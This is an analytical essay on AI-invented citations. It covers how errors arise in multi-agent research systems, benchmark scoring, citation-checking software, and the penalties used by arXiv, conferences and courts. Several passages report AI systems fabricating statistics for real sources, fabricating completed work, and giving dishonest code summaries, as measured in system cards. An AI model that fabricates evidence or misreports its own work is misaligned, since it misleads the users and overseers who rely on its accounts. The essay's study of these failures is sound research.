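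Hirsch and colleagues applied this to three open systems on 20 research questions. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31% of all errors in those reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often attached a made-up statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

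The orchestrator's share may be somewhat too high. The software works backwards and stops at the first error it finds, so when two agents have made mistakes, it counts only the later agent's. AI-Q's note-writing agent made mistakes in 71% of its sampled sentences, compared with 31% for the orchestrator. The method is also only moderately accurate, exactly matching human labels for 38 of 50 sentences (76%).

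Even so, the results suggested two ways to improve AI-Q's citations. In one test, Hirsch and colleagues told its orchestrator not to use information without citations. In another, they gave the orchestrator excerpts from the sources instead of another agent's notes. Each change raised the share of claims with supporting citations from about 64.5% to nearly 70%. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

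This method does not count invented sources separately either. The software uses the system's log to discard any cited address that the system never retrieved. It then counts a sentence whose only source was an invented address together with sentences whose citations were missing or irrelevant. Testers could use the same log to report invented addresses separately.

### What current benchmarks and system cards measure

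*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a prominent test of factual knowledge with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The testing company Artificial Analysis released a revised version in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy. The net score runs from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise it, wrong answers lower it and refusals carry no penalty, much like the penalty rule with t at 0.5. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48.

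The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers that were not fully correct, including refusals. Model A would have a rate of 100% because it never declined to answer, even though only 10% of its answers were wrong. Models B and C would both have a rate of 0%, despite C's 20 invented references, and C would also have the best net score of the three. None of the benchmark's published measures would reveal the difference between B and C.

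Artificial Analysis' legal benchmark, *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, penalises invention more directly. It compares each piece of work with the documents supplied for the task and gives no credit if the work contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. A model that invents a quotation from a contract could therefore receive no credit for the task. But the task score would not show whether the model had invented the quotation or misread a real clause.

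Developers' system cards usually present hallucination as a general accuracy problem. Anthropic's summary of its tests on Claude Sonnet 5 describes hallucination as "markedly improved" but doesn't break it down by kind. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, *Honesty & Hallucinations* lists tests of factual questions, false premises, pressure to lie, and missing tools or context. The test with missing tools comes closest to testing for invented sources, since a model can fail it by making up a tool's output.

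OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven points about the model's safety that the company considers most important. They include cyberattacks, alignment and monitoring, but not factual errors or invented sources.

Developers report some kinds of fabricated evidence separately when an agent describes its own work. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the same card shows a sharp fall in how often the model fabricates completed work. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 gives a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither measure covers invented references.

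## Who should check sources, and what do the checks catch?

Most rules make whoever signs a document responsible for its sources. That is usually reasonable, because the signer should have opened each source anyway and can often confirm that one exists in a minute or two. Preprint servers, conferences, journals and courts add their own checks, which catch many invented works but few citations of real works that don't support the claim. The rules on signers put no duty on the model's developer, although it could look up references before the user sees them.

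### How an existence check works

Citation-checking software splits a reference list into entries. If an entry has an identifier such as a DOI, the software fetches the official record and compares its title, first author, year and journal with the citation. Otherwise it searches for the title in databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex. Tay names nine services that work roughly this way, several of them free.

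A person then has to examine whatever the software couldn't match. Naddaf and Quill describe how *Nature*'s journalists followed the link or DOI, searched the web and then looked through the cited journal's archives. The journalists called a reference invalid only if none of these steps found the work. Of the 100 publications the software ranked as most suspicious, 22 turned out to cite genuine works and 13 remained unresolved, some because they cited regional journals in languages other than English.

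Tay ran a smaller test on 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two search tools for academic papers. The checker matched 93 and flagged the other seven, all of which were real. The three worst cases from Undermind had no DOI, so the checker could match them only by title.

The AI conference ICLR gives some idea of how much work checking takes. According to Naddaf and Quill, GPTZero's software screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to the 2026 conference and flagged 9,000 for people to check. ICLR (2026) reports that senior reviewers examined the flagged references, that the programme chairs then rechecked them all, and that at least three people reviewed each affected paper.

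If three people each spent five minutes on every flagged reference, the work would take 2,250 hours in total. Averaged over all 700,000 references, that is about 12 seconds per reference, or 13 cents at an assumed wage of $40 an hour, plus the cost of the software. If one person instead spent five minutes checking each of the 700,000 by hand, the work would take about 58,000 hours.

The human review was necessary. About 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations, and the test set in *Source or It Didn't Happen* draws on 647 that ICLR rejected for fabricated references. If ICLR rejected no others for this reason, roughly a third of the manuscripts were flagged wrongly.

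### What the check misses

An existence check can't detect a misgrounded citation, or an invented quotation like those in Steven Howe's briefs to the Sixth Circuit. Somebody has to read the source. If that takes 20 minutes each time, checking a paper with 40 references takes more than 13 hours. Tay mentions one tool, SemanticCite, that compares claims with the full text of the cited works and labels each claim supported, partly supported, unsupported or uncertain. Such a tool needs the full text, which is often behind a paywall.

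The check is also unreliable for works that no database lists, such as old books and local reports. ICLR's software flagged papers whose authors had translated a foreign source's title into English. Internal documents are even harder to check. No public catalogue lists company memos, interview notes or trial transcripts, so only someone with access to the files can tell whether one exists.

A database check can miss a fabricated source if the database itself contains it. According to the UNC Law Library, when Judge Castel attached the made-up *Varghese* opinion to the *Mata* ruling, Westlaw and Lexis both imported the opinion's text and added links to the other fake cases it cited. Within days, both companies replaced the text with an image. They now put a warning on rulings that discuss invented authorities and try not to link the fake citations. Since then, only one other court has cited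 *Varghese*, as an example of the danger. Google Scholar, by contrast, can still list an invented paper because somebody cited it.

### Rules for research papers

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced on X that arXiv bans authors for a year if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what a language model produced (Dietterich, 2026). After the ban, arXiv will take their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. Dietterich's examples include hallucinated references and leftover chatbot comments, such as a note to fill in the real numbers.

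According to the same posts, authors are responsible for "incorrect references" in general. But a wrong year doesn't prove that nobody checked the reference, so it shouldn't lead to a ban. The posts don't say how arXiv would treat a chimeric reference that closely resembles a real one.

ArXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a somewhat milder rule to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and they must submit peer-reviewed work first only "in a number of cases". Three such papers typically end the restriction. All co-authors are liable if they agreed to be listed. If the paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves the collaboration to identify and punish whoever posted it.

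Conferences mostly penalize the paper rather than ban the author. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference and let authors appeal. It counted a reference as hallucinated if the work didn't exist, or if the work was real but its details were "egregiously incorrect". ICLR also treats a very poor review containing hallucinated references as an ethics violation, which can get the reviewer's own submissions rejected.

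ACL, the language-processing conference, acted much later in the process. During final checks on papers it had already accepted for 2026, it found over 100 that cited non-existent work and rejected them all. Software flagged the citations and human experts confirmed them. In its statement, ACL calls citing non-existent work a clear violation "whether human-authored or LLM-generated". That wording is sensible because the organisers can show that a work doesn't exist far more easily than they can show who or what made it up.

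The NeurIPS handbook (2026) makes authors responsible for all references and treats hallucinated citations as a violation of its code of conduct, but it sets no specific penalty for them. Penalties for violating its separate code of ethics can include withdrawing a paper's published status and informing the authors' home institutions.

Journal publishers vary more in how they respond. Naddaf and Quill report that Springer Nature withdraws submissions with hallucinated citations, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors neither affect the conclusions nor suggest wider misconduct. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Johnston bars authors from resubmitting work rejected for this reason.

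Publishers do much less about papers already in print. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the *Lancet* audit calls for automated checks before peer review and retrospective screening of published papers. Review articles would be a good place to start, because their fabrication rate was 57% higher than that of other papers and doctors' guidelines often rely on them.

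### Rules for court filings

Under a Florida rule that took effect on June 15, 2026, anyone who signs a court filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited" (Supreme Court of Florida, *In re*, No. SC2026-0673, 2026). The rule applies equally to lawyers and to people representing themselves. A judge who finds a breach must give the signer notice and a chance to respond, and may then impose anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

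The rule puts invention and inaccurate citation in one clause, with the same range of sanctions for both. It doesn't define "accurately cited", so it is unclear whether a correct citation with an invented quotation counts as accurate. The clause also covers only legal authorities, so it wouldn't cover the invented witnesses in the New Mexico murder appeal, though the signer's other promises might.

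The signer's older promise that there are good grounds for the filing is limited to "the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but the new promise has no such limit. Read literally, the rule would put a lawyer in breach even for reasonably trusting a faulty legal database. The judge could choose not to punish that lawyer, because the rule permits sanctions but doesn't require them.

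The same court also stopped lower courts from requiring filers to disclose their use of AI, after several had imposed differing requirements. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires a disclosure section in every paper. Florida's approach seems better suited to the problem of invented sources. A judge who learns that a lawyer used AI still doesn't know whether the cases exist, and a careless lawyer can easily leave out the disclosure, as some researchers in Bienz and colleagues' audit may have done.

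England's High Court ruled in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on a colleague's AI research, have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources. The judges also called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to make sure that lawyers comply. A written policy alone is not enough, because staff may ignore it, as they did at Sullivan & Cromwell.

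| Rule | What triggers it | Who is liable | Does it separate invention from ordinary error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Clear evidence of unchecked AI output | All authors who agreed to be listed | Mostly, but borderline references are undefined |
| ICLR 2026 | A non-existent work or grossly wrong details | All authors, who lose the paper | Partly |
| ACL 2026 | A non-existent work, whoever invented it | All authors, who lose the paper | Yes |
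| NeurIPS 2026 | A hallucinated citation | The authors | It names hallucinated citations but doesn't define them |
| Florida courts | An authority that doesn't exist or isn't accurately cited | The signer, with or without a lawyer | No |
| English High Court | Relying on AI research without checking it | The lawyer, even if a colleague did the research | No, but deliberately misleading the court can be a crime |

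### Do sanctions and screening reduce the rate?

Screening removes some invented references. ACL's final check kept more than 100 affected papers out of its proceedings after reviewers had caught others. It is much less clear whether penalties persuade authors to check their references before submitting.

The large audits can't show whether the newest rules work. Zhao's data end in August 2025 and the *Lancet* audit's in February 2026, before arXiv announced its ban in May and Florida's rule took effect in June. The growing number of court decisions doesn't show it either, because nobody knows how many filings used AI.

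ArXiv's submission figures count papers of every quality, so they don't show whether the ban failed. The share with invented references could have fallen while the total rose. The server received about 30,000 papers a month between March and July 2026, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), and 40,363 in September, according to Gault (2026). On October 1 arXiv limited each author to two new papers a month, yet it received 42,000 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

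A better test would apply Zhao's method to arXiv before and after May 2026 and compare the change with the change on bioRxiv and SSRN. If the rate fell on arXiv alone, the ban would be a likely cause. Even then, authors might just be using a tool to check that cited works exist before they submit, which would remove invented works but leave misgrounded citations.

The ban alone may not deter many people. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity, points out in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that thousands of manuscripts a year may qualify for it. ArXiv's staff would have to judge each case and handle appeals. If they caught one offender in 50, the expected penalty for posting an invented reference would be about a week's suspension.

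Checking every paper would raise those odds, and it may be feasible. ArXiv's nearly 300 volunteer moderators handle about 1,000 papers a day. If those papers had as many references each as ICLR papers, and the same share were flagged, the moderators would have to check about 460 references a day by hand. At five minutes each, that is about 38 hours of work, or eight minutes per moderator. The true figure could be higher, because many physics papers cite articles without their titles, which makes automatic matching harder. Dietterich says arXiv is testing moderation tools based on language models but is a long way from using them.

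### Objections to strict penalties

A false accusation can do serious damage when the penalty is a rejected paper or a year's ban, so it would be reckless to punish anyone based on a software flag alone. ICLR had people confirm every flag and allowed appeals, and arXiv's moderators also consider appeals. This is a good approach as long as the organisation has enough people to do the work.

Strict penalties may also fall hardest on newcomers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* reports that invented references are especially common among small and early-career teams. A ban from arXiv deprives a new researcher of a main way of becoming known, while an established one can rely on their reputation. arXiv also doesn't scrutinize everyone equally, even though the rule is the same for all and checking a reference takes no seniority. It uses software that detects AI-written text to decide which papers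 need scrutiny, and Dietterich has acknowledged that this process and the moderators may be biased.

That method probably draws extra attention to authors who use AI to improve their English, which arXiv allows if they disclose it. Checking whether the references in every paper exist would be fairer because the result doesn't depend on how the paper is written.

Another complaint is that one bad reference reveals little about the rest of a paper. Jessica (2026), in *machine learning research is not serious research*, describes a debate among computer scientists over whether NeurIPS should retract such papers or let the authors correct them. Dietterich told Nature that authors who don't check something this simple may not have checked anything else. There is some support for this, since manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected contained far more invented references on average than those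 they accepted, but an average doesn't show whether a particular paper is unreliable. Springer Nature has corrected papers rather than retracting them when the authors could show that a translation tool or something similar had caused the error and that the rest was reliable.

This suggests that the penalty should depend on how many references were invented and what they support. A single corrupted reference in a background paragraph justifies a correction and perhaps a warning. Eighteen invented references out of 30, as in the urology paper from the *Lancet* audit, justify rejecting the paper. The integrity researcher Anna Abalkina defends arXiv's ban on the grounds that it is aimed mainly at paper mills. But most affected papers contain only one or two invented references, and the announced penalty makes no exception for them.

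ScienceAlert carries two further objections to arXiv's ban. The first is that banning dozens of co-authors for one person's mistake seems harsh, and the second is that arXiv has no equivalent ban for bad arguments or discredited theories. ArXiv's exception for very large collaborations only partly answers the first objection, because it doesn't cover a paper with 12 authors. The second objection is weaker, because moderators can usually establish whether a paper exists without judging its merits, whereas they would have to take sides in a scientific dispute to punish a bad theory.

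Natalie Khalil, whose company sells AI tools for peer review, objects that banned authors will publish elsewhere. Dietterich replies that this doesn't oblige arXiv to host their work. Both are right, which is a reason for servers and journals to screen references as well as ban authors. A banned author's next paper would then face the same check wherever it was submitted.

In court, the burden of checking sources falls heavily on people without lawyers. According to UNC Law Library, they account for about 60% of the American cases in Charlotin's database as of June 2026. Many use a chatbot because they can't afford a lawyer, and they may not know that it can invent a case or how to look one up. Florida nevertheless holds them to the same promise as a lawyer. The argument for this is that an invented case wastes the opponent's and the court's time, whoever filed it. Judges can consider inexperience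 when they choose a penalty, and the frequent warnings in Charlotin's January sample suggest that they often do. Courts could also print a plain warning on their filing forms, with links to free case-law databases. Florida's order still allows courts to educate and warn filers.

### Should the developer share the responsibility?

The case for holding the signer responsible is that only the signer sees the finished document and knows whether a reference will support a medical claim, a court motion or a character's lie in a novel. The signer, unlike the developer, has also made a promise to the reader or the court. A rule about signers can be enforced without proof of which program was used, and it gives the person closest to the claim a reason to read the source.

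Developers sell a product that writes convincing references on request, and they could build in a check that each source exists. Tay explains how academic search tools can do this. The system retrieves real papers and gives each one a label, and the model drafts an answer using the labels. Ordinary code then compares every label with the list of retrieved papers and sends the draft back if one doesn't match. Code also adds the final references, so the model never writes them. Tay's test of 100 references found no invented ones, though it was small and covered only two tools.

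A general chatbot answering from memory has no list of retrieved papers to compare its references against. Its developer could still look up each reference afterwards and mark the ones it couldn't find as unconfirmed. Rao and colleagues' urlhealth program already checks web links in a similar way.

The strongest objection to relying on developers to check sources is that users may stop checking them. A reference marked "verified" looks safe, but the mark would mean only that the work exists. Howe used a tool from an established legal publisher, and the quotations were still false. If developers add such a mark, they should say next to it that nobody has checked whether the source supports the claim.

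The present arrangement also gives developers too little reason to act. When a chatbot invents a reference, an author who uses it risks a ban and a lawyer risks a fine, while the developer mainly risks bad publicity. Each user has to look up the references, although the developer could automate the lookup for everyone. This seems least fair to people who paid for the tool but have no lawyer or library subscription.

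It therefore makes sense to divide the work between developers and the people who sign the documents. Developers are well placed to check that a cited work exists and that its details are right, and could reasonably have a duty to do so or to label the reference as unconfirmed. The signer should remain responsible for whether the source supports the claim, which requires reading it and knowing what the claim is for. A developer's failure to check wouldn't excuse a lawyer who files an invented case.
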